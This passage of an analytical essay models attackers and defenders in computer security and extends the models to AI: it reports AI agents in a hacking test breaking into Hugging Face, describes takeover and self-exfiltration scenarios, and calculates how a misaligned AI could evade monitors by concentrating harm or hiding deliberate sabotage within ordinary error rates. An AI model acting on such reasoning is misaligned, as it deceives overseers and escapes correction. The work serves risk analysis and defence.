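- The most important uses may be so much more valuable than ordinary ones that waiting still pays. The model supports this. In the earlier example with stakes of 1,000 in one year out of 100, persistence would have to fall from 80% to below 19% before the attacker struck in an ordinary year, if stealth stayed at half of persistence. Faster patching would still help, because more of the saved exploits would expire unused.
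- Owners who expect AI to find them new exploits may value the old ones less. This seems to point the other way, since an attacker who can easily replace an exploit has less reason to save it.

Geenens (2026), who works for the security company Radware, argues in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* that attackers are already moving faster. The article cites Zero Day Clock, a project that measures the average time from the public disclosure of a flaw to the first detected attack on it. That average fell from 21.5 days in 2025 to minus eight hours in July 2026, so on average the first detected attack now comes before disclosure. The figure does not measure how long attackers had known about the flaws, so the fall could reflect attackers emptying their stockpiles or finding and using new flaws quickly. A jump in the number of zero-days that attackers use would be a better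 sign of a rush, though it could have other causes, such as better detection. TechInformed reports that Google counted 90 in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 that had held for five years.

Better detection lowers stealth, which leads the attacker to wait for higher stakes, whereas faster patching leads the attacker to strike sooner. With persistence at 80%, cutting stealth from 60% to 20% reduces the value of the means of attack in the die game from 7.75 to 4.69, but raises the best threshold from 2 to 3. A defender who improves only detection should therefore expect fewer attacks in ordinary times, and this drop would not be evidence that the attacker has gone away.

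## What failed attempts cost the attacker

A patient attacker holds back because striking may expose a valuable weapon. A failed attempt can do the attacker much more harm than the loss of a weapon. If the police arrest a bomber, for example, the bombing campaign may end.

### A race between success and capture

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with chance p, and that each failure ends the campaign with chance d. Let E be the attacker's chance of ever succeeding. The first attempt succeeds with chance p. With chance (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails but leaves the attacker free to try again. The attacker is then back at the start, with the same chance E as before. In the remaining cases the campaign is over. Therefore

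E = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)E

and solving for E gives

E = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The denominator is the chance that a given attempt ends the campaign, by success or by capture. E is the share of that chance due to success.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign (d) | Average number of attempts if p = 1% | Eventual success if p = 1% | Eventual success if p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
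| 1% | 50 | 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9% | 5% |
| 50% | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 100% | 1 | 1% | 0.5% |

If failures have no consequences for the attacker, a breach is eventually certain, and halving p only doubles the average wait for it. But if the defender catches the attacker after one failure in ten, the attacker's eventual chance of success falls from 100% to 9%. Over ten years of monthly attempts, a 10% capture rate per failure cuts the chance of a breach from the earlier 70% to 9%, and even a 1% rate cuts it to 46%.

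Catching more of the attackers who fail can therefore reduce the risk more than blocking a few more attempts. Once d is well above p, halving p and doubling d each roughly halve the risk, so the better choice is whichever costs less. Under the lottery form, cutting p from 1% to 0.5% requires raising the defender's effort from 99 to 199 times the attacker's. Catching 20% of failed attackers instead of 10% might require only better cameras. Once the defender catches half of them, though, catching the rest can at most halve the remaining risk.

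The formula assumes that a free attacker will carry on. Suppose instead that the attacker weighs a prize worth B against a loss of L if captured, and that each attempt costs c. An attempt is worthwhile on average only if

pB > c + (1 − p)dL

An attacker who fails and escapes faces the same choice again, so if the first attempt was worthwhile, the next one is too. If an attempt costs nothing and has a 1% chance of success (p), it is worthwhile only when the prize is worth more than 9.9 times the loss from capture, assuming 10% of failures lead to capture (d). If 50% do, the prize must be worth more than 49.5 times that loss. A high capture rate can therefore deter an attacker from trying at all.

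In *The Defender's Dilemma*, a RAND Corporation study of computer security, Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) likewise assume that hackers weigh effort against gain and may leave a hard target for an easier one. They make an exception for a state intelligence service determined to get into one particular system, which must be nearly impenetrable to be safe. Such a service stands to gain a lot, and its officers may be beyond the reach of the victim's police.

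### Methods that the attacker can lose

An attacker who escapes may still lose something. After a foiled break-in, the defender can work out how the intruder got as far as they did and close that route. Suppose the attacker has m separate methods, each with chance p of succeeding on any attempt, and a failure exposes the method with chance e. The attacker keeps using one method until it succeeds or the defender learns of it, and then moves on to the next. For a single method, the earlier formula applies with e in place of d. The chance that at least one of the m methods succeeds is

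1 − (1 − p / (p + (1 − p)e))^m

The table uses p = 1%.

| Number of methods (m) | A failure exposes the method 10% of the time | 50% of the time | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 38% | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 85% | 33% | 18% |

The same figures apply to an organisation that replaces its captured members, if m is the number of recruits and e is the chance of capture. The IRA lost its first London bombing team to arrests at Heathrow in 1973 but still bombed the Grand Hotel eleven years later. A high capture rate protects the defender much less when the attacker has plenty of recruits.

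The calculation treats the methods as separate, but in practice they often share parts, so one failure can expose several of them. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) describe a case from Lockheed Martin, the American defence company where they worked. On 3 March 2009 the company's security team detected an email to five employees, supposedly about an aerospace conference. The attached PDF would have used a flaw in Adobe's software to install a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder control the computer. Adobe had announced the flaw but not yet fixed it.

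A second email came the next day, with a new subject and new recipients but the same sender, flaw and backdoor. The third, on 23 March, came from a new sender under the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup", and its PowerPoint attachment used a flaw that Microsoft didn't yet know about. But the attacker had sent it through the same internet address as the second email, encrypted the hidden program in the same way and tried to install the same backdoor. The team recognised these traces and blocked the attack. Microsoft published a fix seven weeks later.

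The attacker had used up a zero-day exploit, usually the hardest part of an attack to replace, and failed because it had reused parts that were easier to replace. Hutchins and colleagues argue that attackers have to reuse tools to keep intrusions economical, and that each repetition gives the defender another chance. In *C2* (2014), a post to a security mailing list, Guido similarly argues that attackers have limited resources and cannot invest equally in every way of getting in and staying in. However, the defenders chose the Lockheed case as an illustration, and it can include only attempts that they noticed. An attacker who changed everything between attempts would have looked like several unrelated attackers, or might have gone unnoticed.

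How much a failure exposes also depends on what the defender does afterwards. A mail filter that deletes a malicious message stops one attempt, but nobody learns what the attachment would have done. Hutchins and colleagues recommend analysing the rest of the blocked attack to find out. They illustrate this with three attempts from one campaign over seven months. In December the defenders blocked an email and found an unknown exploit inside it. By March the attacker had changed the packaging and the means of delivery, which got the exploit past the defences that had worked in December. The attempt still failed because the exploit was the same. In the terms of the table, the defenders had raised e by studying the blocked December attack.

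### The defender's dilemma and the intruder's

Computer security specialists call the attacker's advantage the defender's dilemma. The RAND report used the phrase as its title in 2015, but it dates back to at least 2002, when *Writing Secure Code*, a Microsoft Press handbook, included a section called "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma". Two of the section's four principles amount to the weakest-link rule, one applied to places and the other to times. The other two are that defenders can prepare only for attacks they know about and must obey rules that attackers can ignore.

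Libicki and colleagues interviewed 18 chief information security officers and found that nearly all of them thought attackers had the upper hand and would keep it. The sample was small and came from informal contacts, so it shows little more than that this opinion is common among large organisations. One officer pointed out that attackers never call to compliment a company on keeping them out, which makes successful defence hard to see.

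Others think the dilemma is the wrong way round. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, replied that a defender needs to detect only one sign of an intruder to start responding. An intruder who spreads to more computers leaves more signs, so larger intrusions should be easier to notice.

The intrusion kill chain gives this reply a structure. The term comes from the American armed forces, whose targeting doctrine has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They call it a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins and colleagues adapted it to computer intrusions, with seven stages:

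1. Reconnaissance: the intruder chooses and researches targets.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packs an exploit and a backdoor into something deliverable, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, often by email.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs.
5. Installation: the backdoor establishes itself on the computer.
6. Command and control: the backdoor contacts the intruder and takes instructions.
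7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what they came to do, such as copying documents.

A defender can stop an intrusion by blocking any one of its stages. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that persistent intruders have "no inherent advantage over defenders". Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, a blog post by a specialist in detecting intrusions, goes further and attributes the idea of the dilemma to people who have never investigated an attack. It argues that defenders can detect an intruder at every stage but one, and that hardly any attacker has the resources for a new exploit at each step, since even Stuxnet used only four zero-days.

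Suppose an intruder has to get through five stages, with an 80% chance of going undetected at each. If the stages are independent, the chance of getting through all five undetected is 0.8^5, or 33%, so the defender detects about two in three intruders despite having only a 20% chance at each stage. This is the weakest-link calculation with the roles reversed, because the intruder now has to succeed every time.

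Success means something different in the slogan than in the reply. If getting into one computer counts as a breach, the attacker needs only one of many possible methods to work. If the breach comes only when the documents are stolen, the attacker must first get through a series of stages. RAND's model uses the second meaning, despite the report's title. It multiplies the chance of getting past an organisation's outer defences by the chance of turning that foothold into serious damage. If the outer defences stop 90% of attacks and the inner ones stop 80% of the rest, only 2% succeed.

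### When nobody is watching

Extra stages help the defender only if somebody is looking for signs of an intruder and can recognise them. Bejtlich admits that detection depends on how much of the network the defenders can see, which they often can't control because other departments own the computers. Libicki and colleagues note that many companies do not use their security tools intelligently.

Poor monitoring can also make the stages succeed or fail together. Suppose the chance of going unseen at each stage is 80% because an analyst is on duty one night in five and nobody is on the other four. The analyst would notice an intruder at any stage. An intruder who completes all five stages in one night then has an 80% chance of staying unseen throughout, instead of 33%. Adding a sixth or seventh sensor would not help, because nobody would read its alerts on the nights when the analyst is away.

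Attackers also learn to avoid detection. RAND's model assumes that tools for spotting intruders lose value as attackers adapt to them, while tools for tasks such as keeping track of an organisation's own computers keep their value. After ten simulated years, attackers could learn to evade only one of the twelve best tools, and that tool had come on the market that year. This result follows largely from the assumption, but it is still a reason not to treat the 80% as permanent.

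Even when detection is good, an attacker's chance of eventual success depends on what happens after they are detected. An attacker who has a 33% chance of success per intrusion and can retry freely needs about three attempts on average, and has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. By the success-or-capture formula, the chance of eventual success is 83% if detection ends the campaign one time in ten and 49% if it does so half the time. It stays at 33% only if every detection ends the campaign.

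The attacker therefore regains the advantage when retries are anonymous and take little money or effort. A defender who can never end the campaign would have to detect the intruder about 60% of the time at each of the five stages, instead of 20%, to have a 90% chance of stopping all ten intrusions.

What an attacker must replace before trying again depends on the stage at which the last attempt failed. If a filter blocks an email at delivery, the attacker may need only a new address. If the defender finds the backdoor after installation, the attacker may lose the exploit, the backdoor and the server that controlled it. Stopping attacks early is safer for the defender, but the attacker tends to lose less. This is another reason to study blocked attacks and work out what the later stages would have been.

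Some failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker because the defender never sees them. An attacker who can buy the same automated filter as the defender can test versions of an attack against it in private until one gets through. The defender may then see only the attempt that succeeds, even if a hundred failed before it.

### Attempts on national leaders

Killing a head of government usually requires somebody to get close with a weapon, and failure has serious personal consequences for the attacker. In *Hit or Miss?*, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2009) collected publicly reported attempts to assassinate national leaders from 1875 to 2004. Of the 298 attempts they found, 59 killed the leader, a success rate of 20%. The rate is nearer one in four among attempts in which the attacker used the weapon.

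With a 20% chance of success per attempt, an assassin who could keep trying would soon succeed. If one failure in ten ended the campaign, the chance of eventually succeeding would be 71%. It would be 33% if half of failures ended the campaign, and 20% if all of them did. Leaders survive partly because few people try to kill them and few who fail can try again. The 298 attempts average little more than two a year worldwide.

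The success rate may be high because an attacker who expects to die or go to prison has a reason to wait for a good opportunity. The rate is also probably an overestimate, because plots that the police stop early may never reach the newspapers.

American records suggest that repeat attackers are rare. *Assassination in the United States* (1999), by Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil, covers all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent public figure in the United States since 1949, or to have approached one in order to attack. Meloy's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015* puts the number of incidents in that study at 74, and describes a later study that found 56 attacks by 58 people. Both studies have slightly more attackers than attacks. If many attackers had tried again, there would probably be more attacks than attackers, although group attacks push the count the other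 way.

Fein and Vossekuil began their work after four incidents that alarmed the Secret Service. In two of them, agents intercepted the would-be assassins before the events they planned to attack. According to KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011), all four cases led to prosecution, and the attackers were either convicted or sent to psychiatric facilities. None of this had made the news, so any count based on press reports would miss these attempts.

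Capturing an attacker prevents a second attempt, even if the threat of capture didn't deter the first. Fein and Vossekuil found that a desire for attention or notoriety played a part in 38% of the incidents they studied, and for such an attacker a public trial may be part of the reward. Meloy found that motive in only one of 58 attackers, but his study relied on public information and included no interviews, which might have revealed it more often. If the 38% figure is closer to the truth, longer sentences would do little to deter many assassins, but quick arrests would still limit each of them to one attempt.

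### What AI agents make cheaper

AI agents can reduce the labour cost of breaking into computers. In the December 2026 cyber range, the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Suppose that an attempt by human specialists costs $10,000, that human and AI attempts each have a 1% chance of success, and that half of all failures expose servers and tools worth $5,000. If we apply the earlier condition but replace capture with the loss of this equipment, a human attempt is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about $1.25 million. For an agent whose attempts cost $168 each, the threshold is about $264,000.

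Labour has become about sixty times cheaper in this example, but the prize needed to justify an attempt has fallen less than fivefold. Most of the remaining cost comes from exposure. Without it, a prize of only $16,800 would justify the agent's attempt. As attempts become cheaper, the defender's deterrent depends more on making failures expensive.

AI could also reduce how much attackers lose when an attempt is exposed. An agent that can write a new backdoor for every attempt leaves fewer repeated traces like those that revealed the third email to Lockheed Martin. If it can also find new exploits, the attacker's stock of methods grows, and losing one matters less. An agent may also finish every stage of an attack before a human analyst has read the first alert.

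Other obstacles stay much the same. The agent still has to get through each stage, and it needs accounts, servers and a way to pay for them, all of which a defender can trace or shut down. If it runs on a company's hosted model, the company may notice the attack and close the account, but it can't do this if the attacker runs the model on their own machines. The threat of prison doesn't deter an agent, though it can still deter the person who launched it if investigators can find them.

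A hundred copies of one agent are likely to try similar methods, unlike a hundred people with different skills, so a defender who studies one failed attempt may be ready for many of the others. Defenders can also use AI to read every alert at any hour, which would remove the most common reason intruders go unnoticed.

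## Breaches the defender can repair

In most of the models so far, one breach ends the contest. But a company that finds an intruder on a laptop can wipe the laptop and carry on, so its defence moves back and forth between two states, held and breached.

Let λ be the breach rate, the average number of breaches per day while the defence is holding. Let μ be the repair rate, the average number of repairs per day while it is breached. If the defence holds for a share A of a long stretch of T days, it suffers about λAT breaches and the defender makes about μ(1 − A)T repairs. Each breach needs a repair before the next one can happen, so in the long run the two numbers are equal. Therefore λA = μ(1 − A), which gives

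A = μ / (λ + μ)

If a breach comes after 100 days on average and takes two days to repair, λ is 0.01 per day, μ is 0.5 per day and the defence holds 98% of the time. The formula uses only the averages, so it doesn't matter whether the breaches come regularly or in clusters.

The two days include the time it takes to discover the breach. If intruders go unnoticed for 48 days on average and the repair then takes two, the defender holds the system only 67% of the time. The weakest-link rule applies here too. If the defender holds each of ten independent systems 98% of the time, it holds all ten at once only 82% of the time.

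### When one breach in a hundred is permanent

At one breach per 100 days and two days per repair, a defender suffers about 36 breaches in ten years. If each has a 1% chance of being irreversible, the chance that all 36 are repairable is 0.99^36, or about 70%, so the chance of a permanent loss within ten years is about 30%.

| Share of breaches that are irreversible | Chance of permanent loss within ten years | Average wait for a permanent loss |
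|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 279 years |
| 1% | 30% | 28 years |
| 10% | 98% | 2.8 years |

The 98% of time held does not measure this risk. A defence that falls once in 1,000 days and takes 20 days to repair also holds 98% of the time, but it suffers only three or four breaches in ten years and has about a 4% chance of permanent loss.

Whether faster repair helps depends on how a breach becomes permanent. If the harm is done at once, as when a thief publishes a secret, repairing in one day instead of two leaves the ten-year risk at 30%. Only fewer breaches or a smaller irreversible share would lower it. Other breaches become permanent only if the defender is too slow. Suppose that repair takes an average of two days, that the harm would otherwise take an average of 198 days to become permanent, and that each has a constant daily chance of happening. The harm then becomes permanent before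 the repair in 2 out of 200 breaches, which is again 1%. Halving the repair time now cuts the ten-year risk from 30% to 17%, about as much as halving the number of breaches would.

### FlipIt, the game of stealthy takeover

A defender who cannot see a breach does not know when to repair it, but can repair on a schedule, changing passwords or reinstalling software whether or not anything seems wrong. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) calculates how often this is worth doing.

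In the game FlipIt, an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a password or a server. Each has a button that always gives them control when pressed, but neither can see the other's presses. A player learns who had control only by pressing, and every press carries a penalty, even if the player was already in control. Each player's payoff is the share of time in control minus the penalties averaged over time. The defender cannot keep the attacker out, so the players decide only when to press.

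Suppose a reset costs the defender as much as one day of control is worth to it, and a takeover costs the attacker as much as five days are worth to it. If both move at regular intervals, and neither knows where in the other's interval a move will fall, then in equilibrium the defender resets every ten days and the attacker takes over every 50. Each takeover lands at a random point between two resets, so it gives the attacker five days of control on average, which equals its cost. The attacker has control 10% of the time and makes no profit. The defender has control the other 90% of the time and spends the equivalent of 10% on resets, leaving a payoff of 80% of what constant control would be worth.

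In this version, the player whose moves cost more always ends up with a net gain of zero. If the costs are equal, each player has control half the time and spends everything it gains.

A defender who can commit to a schedule does better. If the defender announces that it will reset slightly more often than every ten days, an attack costs more than it gains, so the attacker stops playing and the defender's payoff rises to almost 90%. When both sides have equal costs, committing raises the defender's payoff from zero to almost 50%. The commitment has to be believable, though, because once the attacker stops, the defender would rather save the cost of resetting, a temptation that real security teams also face after a few quiet years.

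### Attackers who know when the reset comes

The ten-day schedule fails against an attacker who knows the timetable. Someone with a stolen password can find out when it changes by trying it until it stops working, and after a few changes can predict the next one. This attacker strikes immediately after each reset and keeps control for the whole ten days, at a cost of five. The defender still bears the cost of the resets but almost never has control. To drive this attacker out, the defender must reset more often than every five days, which leaves it with a payoff of about 80%.

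Random timing can help a defender when resetting that fast would cost too much. If the time since the last reset doesn't help predict the next one, an attacker gains nothing from learning when the last reset happened. Van Dijk and colleagues found that when a takeover and a reset cost the same, random resets earn the defender a payoff of 13%, while a fixed timetable earns at most zero. In their simulations, adding a fixed wait before each random wait raised the payoff to 16%. When a takeover cost 1.25 times as much as a reset, the same change raised the payoff from 20% to 48%.

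This advantage depends on the attacker having to make a costly move to find out whether a reset has happened. Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2015), in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, assume instead that the attacker sees every reset without making a move, while the defender sees nothing. Their game has many nodes, such as servers or communication links, each with its own value and costs. An attack takes time to succeed, and a reset stops any attack still under way. Both sides can do only a limited amount at once.

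When the defender resets nodes on a fixed schedule, the attacker does best to attack a node right after its reset or leave it alone until the next one. A later attack takes as much effort but gives the attacker less time in control. An attacker with limited capacity attacks only the nodes that offer the best return for the effort.

If an attack takes two days and costs the attacker the value of five days of control, it is profitable only when the defender's resets are more than seven days apart. A defender who resets at least every two days never loses control, even to an attacker who doesn't care about cost.

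Regular resets are in turn the defender's best reply to an attacker who strikes after each reset with the same probability, because uneven gaps give the attacker more time in control. If the attacker starts a two-day attack after every reset and resets come every seven days, the attacker has control for ten days out of 14. If the gaps alternate between one day and 13, the average gap is the same but the attacker has control for 11 days. The defender therefore has a strong reason to randomize the timing when checking the system takes the attacker a lot of effort, but no reason when it takes none.

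### What regular resetting buys and costs

Resetting limits how long an intruder can stay, even if the defender never detects the intruder. It also makes the attacker repeat the work of breaking in to regain access.

A reset may leave open the route the attacker used. FlipIt assumes that the attacker can always return as easily as before, which is realistic if the defender only reinstalls the same software with the same flaw, but pessimistic if the defender learns from breaches. The kind of reset also matters. Van Dijk and colleagues note that patching a computer will not remove an intruder who got in through a zero-day exploit, while reinstalling its software will.

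A reset also cannot bring back what the attacker has taken. Measuring payoff by time in control suits an attacker who wants to keep using a network, which van Dijk and colleagues distinguish from a one-time mission. A spy who needs an hour to copy a set of blueprints has no use for nine more days of access. New encryption keys protect later messages, but a stolen key may still open earlier ones unless the system was designed to protect them.

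Resetting a computer takes labour and stops somebody from working on it. The main practical advice from FlipIt is therefore to make resets quick and easy. An operator can rebuild a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) from a clean copy much more easily than a physical computer. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to rebuilding virtual machines, changing passwords and replacing encryption keys.

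A defender with some ability to detect intruders can save money by responding to alerts instead of acting on a fixed schedule. Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, model a defender who sees only alerts, some of them false, and keeps updating the probability that an intrusion is under way. The defender has a fixed list of responses, from the cheapest to the most drastic, and the best strategy is to take the next one when that probability passes a threshold. The last response cuts off all outside access. This stops any intruder but also shuts out the organisation's own customers, so a false alarm at that stage causes some of the harm an attacker would have caused.

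### Whether society could repair a failure of AI

The same distinction between repairable and permanent breaches underlies a disagreement about AI policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk. They borrow a definition of resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", which includes steps taken in advance to limit the damage.

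They argue that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Policies that depend on foreseeing each danger before people use the technology are therefore a poor fit. They also object to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because that is a weakest-link defence, which fails if one developer's model leaks or one method of controlling AI stops working.

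Most of the measures they propose should help whatever AI turns out to be like. These include early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and help for software developers to use AI in defence. They concede that other measures, including the open release of models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. But no government can undo an open release once thousands of people have downloaded the model.

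Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience "must become central". They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They see making models safe as only one part of a broad set of defences. Resilience also costs money, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* discusses why governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

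Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, fears a breach that would leave nobody able to make repairs. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of an AI takeover from a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. In a takeover, AI systems would pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter, and anyone trying to stop them would have as little chance as one private citizen against the American military. Even if people survived, Christiano said, it would be "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination". If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the chance of a takeover within three years at roughly 50%. In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

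In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect a worse outcome, human extinction, if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods.

These figures are personal judgements, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Still, resilience as they describe it addresses harms that leave society able to respond. It can help against a takeover only beforehand, by making the first breach less likely or stopping it from growing.

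How much repair could help depends on how quickly the harm becomes permanent. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarises a scenario that Christiano described to Patel. A group of AI agents gains control of the company that built it and copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure of the internet and overthrow the government. Each stage gives people another chance to notice and respond, if they have time. In the earlier race, repair took two days and harm took 198 days to become permanent, so 1% of breaches were irreversible. If the harm took 18 days instead, the share would be 10%, and at one breach per 100 days, a permanent loss within ten years would be almost certain.

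Narayanan and Kapoor reject scenarios in which AI suddenly advances far ahead, largely because organisations take decades to absorb a new technology. That is a good reason to expect AI's economic effects to come slowly, but a weaker reason to expect defenders to repair breaches in time, because intruders don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, while the organisations that must respond are slow to change. Christiano doubts that current risk assessment and governance would detect problems in time. He also worries that thieves could steal a powerful model while its developer was holding it back for safety reasons. The developer could change its passwords afterwards, but the thieves would still have a copy of the model.

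### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach was real, but people remained in control of both companies, and METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, was able to investigate the agents' behaviour and publish its findings the following month. In that sense the breach was repairable, although copied data cannot be made secret again.

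Supporters of resilience can point out that society withstood the Hugging Face incident. Häggström uses it to explain what Christiano fears, describing the takeover scenario as the same incident "on steroids". Both uses are fair. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can break into systems they were never meant to touch, so it should raise estimates of the breach rate. But it provides very little evidence about what share of breaches are irreversible. Even if 95% were, this could have been one of the 5% that are repairable.

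A longer list of repaired breaches would help less than it seems. By the rule of three, a hundred breaches with no permanent loss would put an upper limit of 3% on the irreversible share. At one breach per 100 days, that share would still mean a 66% chance of permanent loss within ten years. The limit would also apply only to breaches like those on the list. More capable agents might turn a larger share of their breaches into permanent ones, and agents that behave recklessly when little is at stake may behave differently when they could win outright. The list would also look reassuring for as long as anyone kept it, because there might be nobody able to record a takeover of the kind Christiano describes.

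## Concentrated and diffuse failures of AI systems

Whether people can repair the harm an AI system does depends partly on how much harm it can do before they respond. In 2021 Paul Christiano called a setting low-stakes if no small number of an AI's decisions matters much and only its average behaviour over a long time does. A system that drafts replies to a company's customers is close to this. One bad reply may cost the company a refund, and the company can retrain the system if the replies stay bad. A system that can transfer the company's whole bank balance at once is not in a low-stakes setting, however well it usually behaves.

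In a concentrated failure, an AI does serious harm in so few actions, or so quickly, that nobody can correct it in time. In a diffuse failure, the harm becomes serious only through many actions over a long time. The terms come from *Notes on handling non-concentrated failures with AI control*, a post by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

### The low-stakes bound

Christiano's formal version uses two quantities. The first, ρ, is the greatest loss that one decision can cause if an aligned system (one that does what people intend) makes all the later decisions. The second, k, is the number of decisions the AI makes before its developers can retrain it on a given one. The setting is low-stakes if ρk, roughly the most damage the AI can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

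If developers can also score every decision correctly, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than

ρ k √T

The square root comes from a compromise over how much each round of retraining changes the AI. Let s be the size of the change. Small changes leave early mistakes in place for longer, which adds loss proportional to 1/s. Large changes make the AI overreact to each new decision, which adds loss proportional to sT. The sum 1/s + sT is smallest at s = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T.

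The next table takes ρ as $10 and k as 100, and ignores the constant factor in the bound.

| Decisions (T) | Greatest possible loss (ρT) | Bound with retraining (ρk√T) | Extra loss if 1% of decisions stay wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 100 million | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| 10 billion | $100 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |

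The bound is useful only when T exceeds k², which is 10,000 here. After that, the average loss per decision falls from $10 at 10,000 decisions to 10 cents at 100 million. The proof works only for convex losses, which have a single valley, so going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. Neural networks don't have this property, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly in practice.

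The last column drops the assumption of perfect scoring. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), add a term ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of errors that training fails to remove. This term grows in proportion to T, so it eventually exceeds the rest of the bound. Harm can therefore keep growing with T, although low stakes limit its rate.

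Copying an AI can raise the stakes even if no single decision becomes more dangerous. Suppose one copy makes 100 decisions a day and its developers retrain it weekly. It makes 700 decisions between retrainings, so k is 700, and if ρ is $10 per decision, ρk is $7,000. With 10,000 copies, k is 7 million and ρk is $70 million.

### How the asymmetry turns round

In a concentrated failure, the AI needs to succeed only once, while the defender must stop it every time. The IRA claimed the same advantage after the Brighton bombing. In a diffuse failure, the defender has this advantage, because they need to notice the AI only once.

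Suppose people have a 2% chance of noticing each harmful act, independently of the others. The chance that they notice at least one of n acts is 1 − 0.98^n.

| Harmful acts needed | Chance that people notice at least one | Chance per act at which the AI would be 90% likely to go unnoticed throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.53% |
| 200 | 98% | 0.05% |

Suppose an AI will accept a 10% chance of being caught. If it needs only one harmful act, it can go ahead even when people notice such acts one time in ten. If it needs 200 acts, the chance of people noticing each one must be no more than about one in 1,900. An AI that can choose would therefore prefer to do its harm all at once, and might wait for a chance to do so, like the patient attackers described earlier.

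The advantage also depends on when people first notice one of the AI's acts. If they have a 2% chance of noticing each act, the first one they notice will be the 50th on average. If 50 acts are enough to cause serious harm, the AI has a 36% chance of completing them all unnoticed. Noticing an act helps only if people then stop the AI, just as catching an intruder helps most when it ends the attack campaign.

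### Harm that nobody recognises

People's attempts to notice harmful acts may succeed or fail together, as an attacker's repeated attempts may. If there is a 10% chance that people can recognise this kind of harm, their chance of noticing any of 200 such acts is at most 10%.

Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. He recognised that such a world could still go badly wrong if people did not understand what the steps were doing.

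In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect this difficulty when AI agents take over research on aligning later AI systems. Much of that research has no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. If developers train agents to win human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test for hidden motives "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

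People can share a blind spot for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Physicists abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They could take decades to correct this mistake without serious harm, but if researchers wrongly conclude that a dangerous AI is safe, its developer may release it before anyone finds the error.

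### Harm that hides in ordinary error

People may be able to recognise a failed task without being able to tell whether the AI failed deliberately. If an AI fails at 10% of its tasks by accident and spoils another 1% on purpose, people could look for the excess by comparing its failure rate with the rate on a group of tasks that nobody has sabotaged.

The next table shows how many tasks they would need in each group. It assumes a 5% significance level, meaning the comparison would report a difference 5% of the time if there were none, and 80% power, meaning it would find the real difference 80% of the time.

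| Failure rate with sabotage, compared with 10% | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% | 200 |
| 15% | 680 |
| 11% | 14,700 |
| 10.5% | 57,800 |

Halving the extra failure rate roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it. At an 11% failure rate, the AI would have spoiled about 147 tasks by the time the comparison was large enough to detect the difference. If 20 spoiled tasks were enough for serious harm, the AI could cause it within 2,000 tasks, and a comparison of that size would detect the difference only 18% of the time. Even a 2% chance of recognising each spoiled task as sabotage would give a 33% chance of recognising at least one of the 20.

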